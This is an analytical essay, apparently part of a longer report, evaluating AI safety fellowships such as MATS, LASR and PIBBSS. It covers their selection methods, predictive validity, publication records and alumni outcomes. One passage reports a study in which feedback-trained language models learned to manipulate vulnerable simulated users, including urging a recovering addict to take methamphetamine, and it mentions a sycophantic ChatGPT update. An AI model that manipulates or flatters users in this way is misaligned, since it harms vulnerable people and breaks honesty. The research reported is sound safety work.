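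Kidd's count is evidence against the claim that most new organizations go wrong, but it weights them all equally. Anthropic alone has more influence on AI than most of the 150 combined, so whether encouraging founders has helped could depend on just a few organizations. The count therefore cannot settle the disagreement, which rests partly on whether Anthropic has made the world safer.

Kidd and Habryka agree more on what a prospective founder should do. Kidd fully endorsed having founders publish their plans for others to criticize. An incubator could easily require this before admitting anyone, which would expose some bad ideas early. It would not identify people who can hire well or manage money, and Habryka admits that even a record of good writing is not a great predictor of success.

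## How applicants are selected and how well selection predicts performance

Fellowships have to use a few hours of evidence to judge how well someone will do research for several months. Most ask for written answers, and many add references, tests or interviews. ARENA, for example, uses a coding test and an interview.

MATS has unusually detailed data on how well such methods work. *MATS fellow selection*, dated May 10, 2026, consists of 31 analyses of applications, mentors' ratings and later publications from five cohorts. It lists no author and was written to help MATS design its selection process for autumn 2026. Its written conclusions sometimes contradict its tables, which are more reliable.

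### The summer 2026 process

Applicants to MATS for summer 2026 began by describing their background and choosing research tracks. A language model rejected people who clearly fell below a minimum standard, but about 90% passed this screen. Language models then scored the remaining applicants against rubrics. In the empirical track, by far the largest, roughly the top 600 then applied to individual streams. Mentors reviewed those applications, invited some people to interviews or further tests, and ranked the ones they wanted.

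MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* gives the numbers for all tracks together.

| Stage | People | Share of all applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 90.4% |
| Reached the streams | 804 | 36.5% |
| Attracted interest from at least one stream | 519 | 23.6% |
| Appeared in at least one stream's ranking | 189 | 8.6% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% |

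Of the 804 people who reached the streams, 638 had chosen the empirical track. Most applicants were rejected before a mentor saw their application, largely because of scores from a language model.

For the empirical track, MATS combined these scores into a single number, the composite:

composite = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

technical execution = 0.50 × machine learning + 0.30 × software engineering + 0.20 × mathematics

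According to MATS's *Does the composite score predict stream rankings?*, MATS first multiplied an applicant's research-skills score by 1.0 if their experience was directly relevant to the streams they wanted, 0.85 if it was "adjacent" and 0.60 if it was "distant".

The real composite runs from 0 to 4, but this example uses a 10-point scale to make the arithmetic easier to follow. Suppose an applicant scores 8 for research skills, 7 for machine learning, 6 for software engineering, 5 for mathematics and 6 for soft skills. Machine learning contributes 3.5 points to technical execution, software engineering 1.8 and mathematics 1.0, for a total of 6.3. If the applicant's research experience is directly relevant, research skills then contribute 4.0 points to the composite, technical execution 2.2 and soft skills 0.9, for a total of 7.1. The composite falls to 6.5 if the experience is adjacent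 and 5.5 if it is distant. An applicant with a perfect 10 for research skills loses 2 points if their experience is distant, which is more than the 1.5 points that perfect soft skills can add.

MATS chose the weights by judgment. Its *Are the composite weights right?* calculates which weights would have best predicted the streams' choices. Research skills would count for 57% of the total instead of 50%, mathematics for 23% instead of 7%, and machine learning for 0% instead of 17.5%. Skill in machine learning may still matter, because people who have it often have the other technical skills too, and the calculation included only 65 people whom streams had ranked. The new weights predicted the choices only slightly better than MATS's weights did, even on the data used to calculate them.

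Mentors look for different skills, so no single set of weights can suit them all. In summer 2026, mentors in interpretability streams gave the most weight to mathematics and research skills, while those in control and oversight streams gave more weight to software engineering and soft skills.

### Predicting which applicants mentors choose

The analysis measures prediction mainly by the AUC ("area under the curve"), which here is the probability that a randomly chosen applicant ranked by at least one stream had a higher composite score than a randomly chosen applicant ranked by none. Guessing would give 0.5, and perfect prediction would give 1.

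Across all applicants in the empirical track, the composite predicts which ones mentors ranked with an AUC of 0.82. That figure is partly circular, because MATS used the composite to decide who reached the streams, and mentors could not rank people they never saw. Among applicants who did reach the streams, the AUC is 0.68, meaning that a ranked applicant has a higher composite score than an unranked one about two times out of three.

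MATS's *How does composite percentile predict outcomes in detail?* recommends rejecting everyone below about the 30th to 40th percentile of those who reach the streams, on the grounds that they have almost no chance. But in its own table, streams ranked 19% of people in the lowest tenth and 30% in the third-lowest, though only 2% in the fourth-lowest. A cutoff at the 30th percentile would have removed about a quarter of the people in the table whom streams ranked (32 of 130).

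Some of the 32 may have reached the streams by a special route, since MATS's *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* mentions several ways MATS advanced people despite low composite scores. But mentors still wanted them, so a strict cutoff would have been a mistake. An AI model may have helped write the faulty conclusion, since the notes on the composite cite a file called CLAUDE.md, the usual name for instructions to Anthropic's coding agent.

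The language model also recommended applicants to particular streams. Streams almost never ranked applicants who had a negative recommendation, but they ranked only about 3% of those with a positive one, so the recommendations helped rule people out but did little to identify the best applicants.

### Predicting how fellows perform

A ranking shows how much mentors liked an application, not whether the applicant became a good researcher. To assess performance, MATS has mentors' ratings of fellows on skill in their research area, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to MATS's mission. The summer 2026 fellows had no ratings yet when the analysis appeared, so it could not compare the composite with their performance, but it could test older signals, including a timed coding test from the company CodeSignal.

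MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* covers the three cohorts before summer 2026. Scores on the CodeSignal coding test predicted admission fairly well, with AUCs of 0.71, 0.70 and 0.78. But among the people MATS admitted, those with higher scores did not tend to get higher ratings from their mentors. The correlations were −0.11, −0.18 and +0.02, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that scores and ratings put fellows in exactly the same order.

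Range restriction could explain part of this result. Mentors rate only the people MATS admits, most of whom presumably did well on the test, and small differences in scores cannot account for large differences in performance. In the same way, height is a poor guide to who plays best on a basketball team where everyone is tall. If the correlation among all applicants is *r*, and scores vary only *u* times as much among fellows as among applicants, the correlation among fellows will be about

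*ru* / √(1 − *r*² + *r*²*u*²)

If *r* is 0.4 and *u* is 0.5, the result is 0.21, so a useful test would look only about half as useful.

Fellows admitted with low test scores can also distort the result, because they usually had some other strength. *My MATS 11.0 application experience* describes a mathematics and computer science graduate who scored 435 out of 600 on a newer coding test but joined an OpenAI stream in autumn 2026, apparently because of a research proposal. If fellows like this do well, coding scores can appear unrelated or even negatively related to performance among fellows, although they would help to sort the full applicant pool.

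The data therefore give good reason to ignore small differences in coding scores when choosing between strong applicants, but they do not show that MATS could safely admit people who cannot program. *MATS fellow selection* recommends dropping the coding test or giving it less weight, but MATS has kept a coding assessment and made it longer. MATS tells empirical-track applicants for the winter 2027 cohort to expect a 20-minute reasoning test and, if they advance far enough, a coding assessment of three to five hours. The program starts in January, so nobody can yet tell whether the new tests predict performance better.

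Range restriction also affects the one comparison between the composite and an outside measure. Anthropic and OpenAI researchers who mentor together gave some summer 2026 applicants a five-hour take-home test. MATS's *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* found a correlation of 0.05 between composite and test scores. The 87 people in the comparison had all passed several rounds already. With a sample that small, the true correlation for that group could be anywhere from about −0.17 to 0.26.

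### How much of the difference applications explain

MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* combines the coding test with education, experience and, in two cohorts, reviewers' scores. Together these explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variance in mentors' ratings of fellows in the three cohorts, on a scale where 0% is no better than guessing the average and 100% is predicting every rating exactly. The paper's text says the features explain less than 25%, which is true of only one cohort.

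Even the figures in the table are probably too high, because the analysis tested each cohort's model on the same 55 to 67 fellows used to fit it. A model with enough features will match some of the differences between fellows by luck. The first cohort's model appears to have had five features and the other two nine each. That many features with no real connection to the ratings would explain about 9%, 14% and 17% of the variation in ratings by chance. A standard correction for this lowers the three results to roughly 0%, 23% and 12%.

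The ratings may not be very accurate either. MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* found that a single factor explained 60% to 69% of the variance in the four ratings, compared with the 25% expected if the ratings were unrelated. This suggests a halo effect, in which a mentor's general opinion of a fellow affects every rating. For example, a mentor who is pleased with a fellow's experiments may also rate their knowledge of AI safety highly without having learned much about it.

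However, some people really are good at everything. *Performance Appraisal Part 2*, a textbook chapter, calls this "true halo", as opposed to "halo error", and the MATS data are not enough to tell the two apart. It would help to have a second person rate the fellows' finished work without knowing the mentors' opinions. MATS already uses a double-blind review to decide on extensions, but *MATS fellow selection* found only a weak relationship between its reviews of fellows' work and mentors' ratings. One of them may be inaccurate, or they may measure different things.

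It is also hard to tell from mentors' ratings of fellows whether selection has improved. MATS's *Cross-cohort validation & discovery (7.0–10.0)* reports that the average rating stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 for four cohorts, even though applicant numbers were rising and reviewers began scoring applications centrally in the fourth. Later fellows may have been no better, or they may have been better but mentors had come to expect more.

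Replacing human reviewers with language models could make selection worse. In two earlier cohorts, human reviewers' scores explained 16% to 18% of the variance in mentors' ratings. When MATS later had a language model sort the same people's experience by level of expertise, the results explained only 5% to 6%. MATS's *Would 10.0 features have improved on 9.0's review approach?* rightly calls this comparison unfair, because the summer 2026 rubric was much more detailed than a simple sort. MATS could make a fairer comparison by applying the full rubric to the old applications.

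The problem also occurs outside AI safety. In *A Critical Disconnect*, Burkhardt, Parekh and colleagues studied five American training programs for emergency doctors and found that the selection factors did not correlate with interns' performance.

### Work tests and interviews

Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, selects his MATS fellows mainly by having applicants do research. In his 2025 call for applications, *Neel Nanda MATS applications open due Aug 29*, he asks them to spend about 12 hours, and at most 20, on an interpretability problem of their choice and write up what they learned. They can use AI models as much as they like, because he wants to see how well they do research with the tools they would actually have.

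About 32 people then enter a five-week paid online program, which ends with a two-week research project in pairs. Nanda chooses about eight of them for the full fellowship, based mostly on that project. For summer 2026, the online program ran from February 2 to March 6, with decisions in mid-March (Ha, 2025, *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!*).

This approach gives people without impressive credentials a better chance. In one cohort, five of Nanda's eight fellows had done very little interpretability research before. The process also gives him weeks of evidence about each finalist, while most mentors have only an essay and a short interview. He still calls his judgments of applicants' potential "super noisy". The process suits people who can find 12 free hours for an application and then five weeks for a trial that most participants do not pass. Nanda tries to make the time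 worthwhile for participants, and he helped eight to ten people from one trial write papers even though they did not continue.

MATS has tried to test research judgment more efficiently. In summer 2026, 393 applicants took an exercise on what to investigate in a fictional research scenario. MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* reports that streams ranked 47% of applicants with the top grade and 12% of those with the bottom grade. The exercise predicted rankings with an AUC of 0.63, about as well as the composite did for the same people. The two scores were almost unrelated, so using both could improve selection. But mentors may have seen the exercise results before ranking applicants, in which case the exercise predicted the rankings partly because it influenced them.

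Experienced researchers often disagree about what good judgment looks like. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked AI safety researchers to rate research proposals written by an AI model. Before discussing the proposals, the researchers agreed on which of two was better an estimated 53% of the time, barely more than chance. After discussion, agreement reached 77% on a smaller set of pairs, limited to those where the researchers felt confident and had given the two proposals clearly different scores. The best AI model agreed with the researchers on 60% of those pairs.

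Some of the proposals may have been too similar for the choice to matter. But if applicants' ideas are equally hard to compare, one mentor may reject a proposal that another would have liked. The graduate who joined the OpenAI stream had also applied to eight other streams and was rejected from all of them.

Interviews are often short. That graduate had a single 25-minute interview, which included a talk on a paper assigned the day before. *My experience applying to MATS 6.0* describes rejections as normal even after interviews that seemed to go well, because each mentor could take only a handful of people. Scott Emmons, an AI safety researcher, says he does not do especially well when he has to solve problems on the spot. The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley once rejected him for an internship, and he later did a PhD there.

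His comment appears in *Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy* (LawrenceC, 2023), which also includes a small study by an anonymous senior researcher. The researcher listed 60 junior people already interested in AI safety whom they had met before 2021, then estimated on a 10-point scale how promising each had seemed at the time and how promising each seemed now. The average change was 0.05 points, so the first impressions were neither too generous nor too harsh on average.

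First impressions were much less reliable for individuals. The changes in ratings had a standard deviation of 1.37 points, which typically means about a third of people moved up or down by more than that. Most ratings were between 5 and 8. The two people who now seemed most promising had first struck the researcher as "somewhat above average" and "below average". The researcher guessed the earlier ratings after learning how people's careers had gone, which probably made the first impressions look more accurate than they were.

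A longer trial reduces the uncertainty but does not remove it. Beth Barnes, who was running a project to evaluate AI models when LawrenceC wrote, had often felt very unsure about candidates even after extended work trials. Their performance seemed to depend heavily on whether they worked in the office and how much attention she gave them. She also cared more about how fast they would improve than about their current skill, and their rate of improvement was even harder to judge.

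### What applying costs

More thorough selection takes more of applicants' time. In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, yeedrag (2025) recorded the hours spent applying to seven programs.

| Program | What it involved | Hours | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | Application, coding test, stream questions, work test | 22 | Rejected |
| Astra | Application, coding test, work tests, five-hour research task, interview | 17.5 | Offer |
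| SPAR | Application, project questions, two interviews | 9 | Offer |
| LASR Labs | Application, machine-learning test | 4 | Withdrew before the last interview |
| MARS | Application, project questions | 4 | Rejected |
| ERA | Application, recorded answers, one-hour interview | 3.5 | Offer |
| CHAI internship | Application, programming test | 3 | Undecided at the time |

The applications took about 61 hours in total, counting the coding test once because MATS and Astra both accepted it. ERA's application took a fifth as long as Astra's, and yeedrag liked ERA's process best because the questions were challenging. It is unclear whether ERA selects fellows any less well.

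MATS says most people finished its first application for summer 2026 in one to two hours. If the 804 people who reached the streams each spent another 10 to 20 hours, all the applicants together spent roughly 11,000 to 19,000 hours, or about 90 to 150 for each offer. This rough estimate could be too high if people who write about their applications are unusually diligent. The graduate who got into the OpenAI stream spent 35 to 40 hours, more than half of them writing 4,500 words of answers for nine streams, and regretted applying to so many. MATS's *10.0 process & design questions* supports this view, reporting that people who applied to more streams did better mainly because they were stronger applicants to begin with.

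People with children or a demanding job have more trouble finding unpaid hours for applications. GovAI and Horizon pay applicants for their work tests, and other programs could do the same for any test that takes more than an hour or two. Late decisions also cause problems. The same graduate had only a few days to accept and had to leave a master's program and cancel housing in another city.

### Who has an advantage

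Applicants who already know someone in the field do better. MATS's *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?* found that streams ranked 19.6% of applicants who had a reference from an AI safety organization and 7.2% of those who did not. People who live near Berkeley or London, or who could afford to do an unpaid project, can get such references much more easily. But 140 of the 189 applicants whom streams ranked had no such reference, so it is not essential.

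There is only weak evidence that applicants with insider references are better, though this is plausible because many have already worked in the field. MATS's *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* found that, in the previous cohort, the 32 fellows with such a reference had an average rating of 7.65, compared with 7.31 for the 54 without one. Knowing about the reference did not improve predictions based on reviewers' scores. *MATS fellow selection* nevertheless recommends pointing these references out to mentors. That seems unwise, because it would increase insiders' advantage with little evidence that it would produce better fellows.

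MATS also asked applicants to rank the risks from AI and scored how closely their order matched its own. MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* reports that streams ranked 15.1% of the fifth of applicants who agreed most with MATS's order and 3.8% of the fifth who agreed least. The question is an easy way to find people who know the field, but it also penalizes those who know it well and disagree with MATS, and applicants can learn the expected answer. Grading applicants on how well they defend their order would be fairer.

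Programs and even individual mentors differ in how they treat AI-written answers. Nanda recommends using AI models. MATS forbids them for any part of an application unless a form or test explicitly allows them, and it may disqualify applicants who break this rule. For summer 2026, it ran applicants' answers through Pangram, software that estimates whether AI wrote a text. MATS's *Did AI-detected text in applications hurt outcomes?* reports that Pangram flagged at least one answer from 37% of the applicants it checked. Among applicants who answered the most commonly answered question, streams ranked 5.1% of those whose answer Pangram flagged and 9.7% of those whose answer appeared human-written.

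The flagged answers may have been worse, so this doesn't show that anyone marked applicants down for using AI. Pangram claims to be 99.98% accurate, but Indicator's *What I learned running an adversarial test on an AI text detector* says such tools remain divisive, even though a recent study found they work far better than older ones. The main risk is to people who write their own answers and then use AI to correct their English, since a detector may not distinguish editing from writing. MATS used language models to grade these applications, so it should at least tell applicants whether they may use one to fix their grammar.

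### What a rejection means

MATS says it accepts only about 4% to 7% of applicants. At such rates, even a fairly good selection process rejects most of the best applicants. Suppose a program's scores explained 25% of the variance in how well all its applicants would perform, and that both scores and performance followed a bell curve. If the program accepted the top 6% by score, it would reject about three-quarters of the 6% who would have performed best, though it would still admit about four times as many of them as a lottery would. If the scores explained half the variance, the program would reject almost 60% of them.

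LawrenceC knew people who had given up on AI safety after one or two programs turned them down, and thought most took rejection too seriously. OpenAI had rejected LawrenceC for internships twice without an interview. Barnes never got an interview for an internship at a large technology company. She thinks she probably scored below the usual standard on the coding test for MLAB, which admitted her anyway. Because both eventually succeeded, their cases don't show how often rejected applicants would have done well, though they do show that one rejection is weak evidence against an applicant.

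Programs can make rejections worse by handling them badly. According to yeedrag, SPAR sent a rejection by mistake to an applicant two mentors wanted to work with, and MARS sent an email that revealed the names of everyone it had rejected in that round. CHAI told all its applicants that they had reached the second stage, and an hour later sent a correction to those who had not.

MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* found that streams ranked 15.2% of returning applicants in summer 2026 and 6.2% of first-timers. Some of the difference must arise because people who came close to getting in are more likely to reapply. It says the gap narrows substantially among empirical applicants who reach the streams, but the figures it gives for them, 25.9% and 14.6%, are further apart in percentage points. MATS encourages people to reapply and says that an earlier rejection does not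 count against them.

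## The research fellows produce and whether programs narrow the field

Fellows mostly produce papers, along with blog posts, software and benchmarks (standard tests for comparing AI models). Most technical papers go to three large machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, whose main programs accept roughly a quarter of submissions. Workshops, which are smaller meetings attached to these conferences, usually review papers more lightly and accept a much larger share. A paper can appear at a workshop first and at a main conference later, so "accepted at NeurIPS" can refer to either the main program or a workshop. A preprint may have had no outside review.

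It also matters whether a program counts people or papers. If 16 fellows work alone and 12 of them publish one paper each, the publication rate is 75% and the program has produced 12 papers. If they work in four teams of four and three teams publish one paper each, the rate is still 75%, but there are only three papers.

### How many fellows publish

MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* has the most complete figures for any independent program. The table regroups them by whether fellows stayed for an extension.

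| Cohort | Published, main program only | Published, with extension | Published, all fellows tracked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 2023–24 | 14 of 26 (54%) | 19 of 25 (76%) | 33 of 51 (65%) |
| Summer 2024 | 26 of 42 (62%) | 31 of 33 (94%) | 57 of 75 (76%) |
| Winter 2024–25 | 19 of 27 (70%) | 37 of 46 (80%) | 56 of 73 (77%) |
| Summer 2025 | 10 of 21 (48%) | 47 of 75 (63%) | 57 of 96 (59%) |
| Winter 2026 | 12 of 87 (14%) | None yet | 12 of 87 (14%) |

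Of 382 fellows, 215 (56%) had at least one publication. Excluding the latest cohort, which had only about six months to publish, the rate is 69%. The figures do not separate workshop papers from main conference papers, and they may include papers that fellows wrote in later jobs.

In the first four cohorts, 75% of fellows with an extension had published, compared with 59% of the others. The extra months probably helped, but mentors also have to endorse fellows for an extension, so those who stay are likely to be stronger. In the two most recent cohorts, an applicant's earlier publication record was the best predictor of later publication, so the publication count partly measures whom MATS admitted.

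MATS reported that mentors in winter 2023–24 thought 43 of the 56 fellows they assessed (77%) could produce a first-author paper at a top conference within a year. More than two years later, 65% of the fellows tracked from that cohort had published something. Mentors may have been too optimistic, but MATS had asked what fellows could achieve "if they wanted to", and some fellows may have taken jobs that do not lead to papers.

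MATS gives two conflicting rates of peer-reviewed publication for the 36 fellows in its 2024 extension. In its summary, MATS says that 75% published in some form, "of which 57% got accepted to a conference", which would be about 43% of the cohort, or 15 people. Further down, it says that 57% of the whole cohort, or about 21 people, published a peer-reviewed paper. Neither figure separates workshops from main conferences, and fellows were submitting to both. Only 16 fellows answered the survey at the end of the extension and 18 answered the follow-up, so the percentages may not describe all 36.

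Each LASR Labs team writes a paper, which can be a preprint, a workshop paper or a conference paper. In 2023, four of the five groups had papers accepted at NeurIPS workshops or at ICLR. LASR Labs reports that all five papers from 2024 were accepted at NeurIPS workshops. It also reports that half of the spring 2025 papers were accepted at NeurIPS, without specifying whether this means the main conference. Its later announcement lists three papers at the main NeurIPS conference in 2025, one of them chosen for a talk, and a best-paper award at an ICML workshop.

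This is a strong record for a small program. It does not show that LASR's fellows are more productive than MATS's, because LASR counts papers by teams while MATS counts individuals, and because LASR chooses projects that can become a paper in 12 weeks.

### Two papers and what became of them

MATS highlights a project from its summer 2024 cohort that examined what happens when a company trains a language model to please its users. Marcus Williams worked on it as a fellow with Micah Carroll, a researcher at Berkeley. The team rewarded models for positive feedback from simulated users, some of whom were easy to manipulate. The models learned to manipulate those people, even when they made up only 2% of users, and behaved normally with everyone else. In one simulated therapy session, a model advised a recovering addict to take a small amount of methamphetamine.

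ICLR accepted the paper for its main conference in 2025. That April, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT too flattering, and said that training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. The incident supports the paper's general warning, but flattering everyone is different from singling out vulnerable people. The study used simulated users, so it cannot show how often real people would reward a model for manipulating them.

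In 2024, a LASR team of four, supervised by Joseph Bloom, studied sparse autoencoders, which are meant to separate a language model's internal activity into features that people can understand. The team found that a feature could appear to detect every word beginning with "s" but fail on "short", because a narrower feature for that word activated instead. They called this "absorption". This matters for safety because someone using such a feature to detect deception, for example, could miss cases without knowing it.

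Other researchers added absorption to a benchmark for sparse autoencoders and designed versions that show less of it. The LASR paper came out in September 2024 and reached the main NeurIPS conference more than a year later, so a count at the end of the program would have included only a preprint. By the time of the conference, Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind had made sparse autoencoders a lower priority because simpler methods did better on a practical test. The paper was still useful, since it identified a flaw in a method that many people were adopting.

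In both cases, and in the subliminal learning project at Anthropic, fellows found a fault in an existing kind of AI system and could demonstrate it with experiments. Work like this suits a short fellowship.

### What ten weeks leaves out

After the ten-week MATS program in winter 2023–24, many fewer mentors said it had advanced their own research agenda than had expected it to. MATS attributed this mainly to first-time mentors expecting too much. One mentor thought the research had mattered less than the experience of mentoring.

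Theoretical work is harder to fit into the time available. In *Why I funded PIBBSS* (2024), Ryan Kidd of MATS describes researchers he calls "Connectors", who link theory to experiments and sometimes start new lines of research. He thought training them would ideally take 12 to 24 months, but MATS then offered ten weeks and an optional four-month extension. MATS also chose fellows to suit its mentors rather than for their original ideas. Kidd was therefore not surprised that most fellows were "Iterators", who make progress by running one experiment after another.

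MATS now offers longer extensions, which let a fellow stay for about 14 months. According to MATS, the theory track includes work on AI welfare and on when people can justifiably trust an AI system. MATS expects theory to take longer than experiments and many fellows to continue after the program. It still wants a concrete product by the end, which can be a paper, a proof, or a conceptual write-up. That rule is sensible if MATS gives full credit for a clear explanation of why an approach failed.

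Short programs can also start new lines of research when the work is experimental. One mentor credited the winter 2022–23 cohort with "the whole line of steering vectors", a way to change a model's behavior by adding numbers to its internal activity. MATS says it helped pioneer this approach. The time limit is therefore a bigger obstacle to slow work than to new ideas.

### How a program could narrow a field

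Mentors at MATS choose fellows and often propose their projects, so fellows tend to learn the kind of research established researchers already do. Some fellows later influence what new fellows learn. Marius Hobbhahn, for example, went through MATS, founded Apollo Research and later advised MATS on which mentors to accept. Funders can reinforce this pattern because they find it easier to judge an approach that has already produced papers.

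In its report on winter 2023–24, MATS worried that supporting too much of one style of research could unintentionally steer the whole field. It estimated that the field had about 500 technical researchers, compared with about 60 fellows in each MATS cohort. It also acknowledged that its funding depended partly on how enthusiastic funders were about its mentors.

MATS has published figures on research areas for several cohorts, but what it counted has varied. The summer 2023 figures come from MATS's *Summer 2023*.

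| When | What MATS counted | Interpretability | Other areas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023 | Projects | About 20%, mechanistic only | Evaluations and demonstrations about 33% |
| Winter 2023–24 | Final talks | 52%, including 37% mechanistic | No comparable figures |
| Winter 2024–25 | Fellows | 23% | Oversight and control 31%, evaluations 22%, agency 13%, governance 10% |
| January 2026 | Kidd's estimate for the program | Part of a combined 70% with evaluations, oversight and control | Governance about 10% |

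These figures do not show MATS becoming steadily narrower. Interpretability seems to have grown, then shrunk after MATS decided it had too much. Interpretability, evaluations, and oversight and control together accounted for 77% of fellows in winter 2024–25 and about 70% of the program a year later. Since then, MATS has added biosecurity and field-building.

The winter 2024–25 data also make it possible to see where in the selection process variety disappears. A standard measure of variety is the effective number of areas:

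effective number = 1 / (*p*₁² + *p*₂² + … + *p*ₙ²)

Here each *p* is one area's share of the total. The result is 5 if five areas have equal shares and 1 if one area has everything. Using the counts from MATS, the result is 4.8 for mentor applicants, 4.7 for accepted mentors and 4.4 for fellows. MATS had deliberately accepted some lower-rated mentors to make the research more varied, and it lost almost no variety when selecting mentors.

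The allocation of fellows narrowed the range of research further. Interpretability mentors had an average of 2.6 fellows each, compared with 1.7 for mentors in agency (the study of how goal-directed systems behave) and 1.3 in governance. Some agency and governance mentors may have wanted only one fellow, but counting mentors alone still overestimates how much of the program goes to less common research.

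### Leventov's letter and Wentworth's streetlight

Broad categories cannot show whether researchers in different areas share the same assumptions. Roman Leventov made this kind of criticism in *An open letter to SERI MATS program organisers* (2023), written when MATS was called SERI MATS. He thought independent alignment researchers needed to be unusually good at the philosophy of science because the field had no settled theories or methods. University students can absorb good habits from their supervisors over several years, but a program that lasts a few months has to teach those habits directly. Leventov found almost nothing on the philosophy of science in the MATS seminars.

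He also thought newcomers paid too much attention to current language models. He argued that AI companies planned to use these models to do alignment research, which would probably produce new kinds of AI. Studying today's models in detail might then be of little use.

One commenter replied that engineering teaches people to think concretely and lets them run experiments quickly, which makes it harder to stay wrong. MATS answered that it already ran workshops on research strategy and offered individual support. Leventov welcomed this and said MATS seemed to be doing most of what he had suggested, though outsiders could not see it. Another commenter thought Leventov should have written to the mentors, since the organizers probably deferred to them on research philosophy. MATS confirmed that mentors had the final say on the projects they offered.

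Leventov guessed that the field would do best with five to seven approaches, or even fewer, and wanted most of the effort to go into developing existing ones. MATS preferred to support a varied set of approaches that might prove useful under different circumstances. Leventov's more useful suggestion today is that if AI does much of the research, programs should put more effort into training people to find its mistakes.

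John Wentworth's *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024) is a harsher criticism. Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, compares the field to a drunk man who looks for his keys under a streetlight because that is where he can see. In his example, two graduates join a program such as MATS or AI Safety Camp. Alice works on how to extract the knowledge inside an AI model, realizes after a few months that she is making no progress, and moves to governance. Bob works on having AI models debate each other and gets some modest results. He continues and funders keep paying him, although his work may do nothing to solve the main problem.

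For example, suppose 100 fellows start on hard problems and 100 on easy ones, and 20 of the first group and 80 of the second have results by the end. If only those with results continue, hard problems fall from half of the field's work to a fifth, even though nobody has decided they are less important.

Wentworth admits that this can happen even when the easy problems are the right ones to work on. He assumes they mostly aren't and refers readers elsewhere for the argument. His example explains how a field could drift without showing that AI safety has drifted in the wrong direction. A later reviewer of the post replied that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is sensible, because researchers should favor problems they can make progress on.

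Selection at MATS is also weaker than in his example. Most fellows who apply for an extension get one, and they don't need a publishable result by then, so Alice could probably have stayed. The pressure is likely to be greater afterward, when she has to find a job or a grant.

Wentworth mainly blames recruitment through university effective altruism groups, which he says attract fairly typical science undergraduates. He thinks progress on the hardest problems requires roughly the technical ability of a physics PhD graduate. The same reviewer said he was wrong about the backgrounds of MATS fellows, and 28% of the winter 2023–24 cohort had a PhD or were working toward one. That only partly answers Wentworth, who does not consider a PhD in machine learning equivalent to one in physics.

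### A program for unusual ideas

In 2024, Kidd gave $25,000 to PIBBSS, which recruits researchers from other disciplines, because he thought other institutions neglected the speculative work it supports. He praised Adam Shai's project, which used ideas from physics to study the internal workings of AI models, and Gabriel Weil's, on using tort law to make AI companies pay for harm. He worried most that PIBBSS was moving toward ordinary interpretability research, which might be easier to fund.

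Nora Ammann, who co-founded PIBBSS and had recently stopped running it, gave a different reason for the change. After two years, she was not entirely happy with the research PIBBSS had produced. She had seen intriguing theories come to nothing because nobody had found a way to test them. She wanted about 10% to 15% of fellows to do experimental machine learning, but thought PIBBSS might lose something essential if the share went above 20%.

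The researcher Adam Scholl asked whether PIBBSS would have admitted Darwin or Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, since neither seemed to depend on quick feedback from existing systems. Lucas Teixeira, the research director, thought it would have, and said that Shannon had probably benefited from the engineering of his day. But he acknowledged that a PIBBSS program that supported researchers for longer than the fellowship was closely tied to his own taste in research. A program created to broaden the field can therefore also narrow it if only a few people choose what it supports.

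### Telling narrowing from convergence

A decline in theoretical work could mean that programs are narrowing the field or that researchers have learned what works. The reasons people change direction are better evidence than the number who do. Nanda's team deprioritized sparse autoencoders after testing them against simpler methods, which looks like learning what works. It would be narrowing if researchers left a promising theory because nobody would pay them to continue. PIBBSS's change could be both, since Ammann had scientific reasons for it and Kidd saw a financial advantage.

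Programs could ask former fellows why they changed topics and whether they would have stayed with their original topics if they had had more money. MATS could also ask experts from outside the field to rate theoretical and experimental proposals without knowing who wrote them. If the experts rated both kinds equally highly but only the experimental researchers found funding, Wentworth would have a much stronger case.

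There is already some reason to worry about theory. Kidd reported in 2024 that employers had little demand for Connectors and that large funders were moving away from agent foundations and interpretability. Worldviews are a similar concern. MATS's streams tended to favor applicants who ranked the risks from AI as MATS does, so even a program with seven tracks can select people who think alike about what could go wrong.

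## What participants do afterward and how much the programs cause

Most alumni of the better-known fellowships seem to go on working on AI safety. It is much harder to tell how many would have done so anyway, because the programs have published hardly any evidence beyond their alumni's own guesses.

### Where alumni go

In its 2024 alumni survey, MATS asked people what they were doing and what the program had changed. MATS reports that 78% of the 72 respondents were doing alignment research, 49% in a job or internship and 29% independently. An independent researcher may have a good grant and a clear plan, or may be filling time between job applications. One respondent had been applying for safety positions for years and found short-term grants too stressful to live on.

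Only 46% of eligible alumni replied, so the true share doing alignment research could be anywhere from 36% (if none of the others were) to 90% (if all of them were). MATS has since reported that 80% of its alumni from before 2025 went on to work on AI safety. That makes the lowest figures unlikely, although some of those people may have left the field.

In the same survey, 78% of respondents thought that, without MATS, they would "possibly" or "probably" not have produced their publication. This figure combines two very different answers, since someone who thinks there is only a 10% chance that it would not have happened can honestly say "possibly". Some respondents thought MATS had brought their publication forward, 10% by more than six months and 14% by one to six months.

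Many alumni also seem to have been committed to the field already, since 30% said they would have attended MATS without a stipend. People this motivated are more likely than most to enter AI safety without help, but some could still have failed to get in because they had no mentor.

A few alumni thought MATS had set them back. Without MATS, one would have spent more time learning to code. Another would probably not have gone into technical research, and was less than 70% sure the change was for the better. A third came away feeling out of place in the AI safety community and became less involved. These few cases show why an evaluation should count the people a program puts off as well as those it helps.

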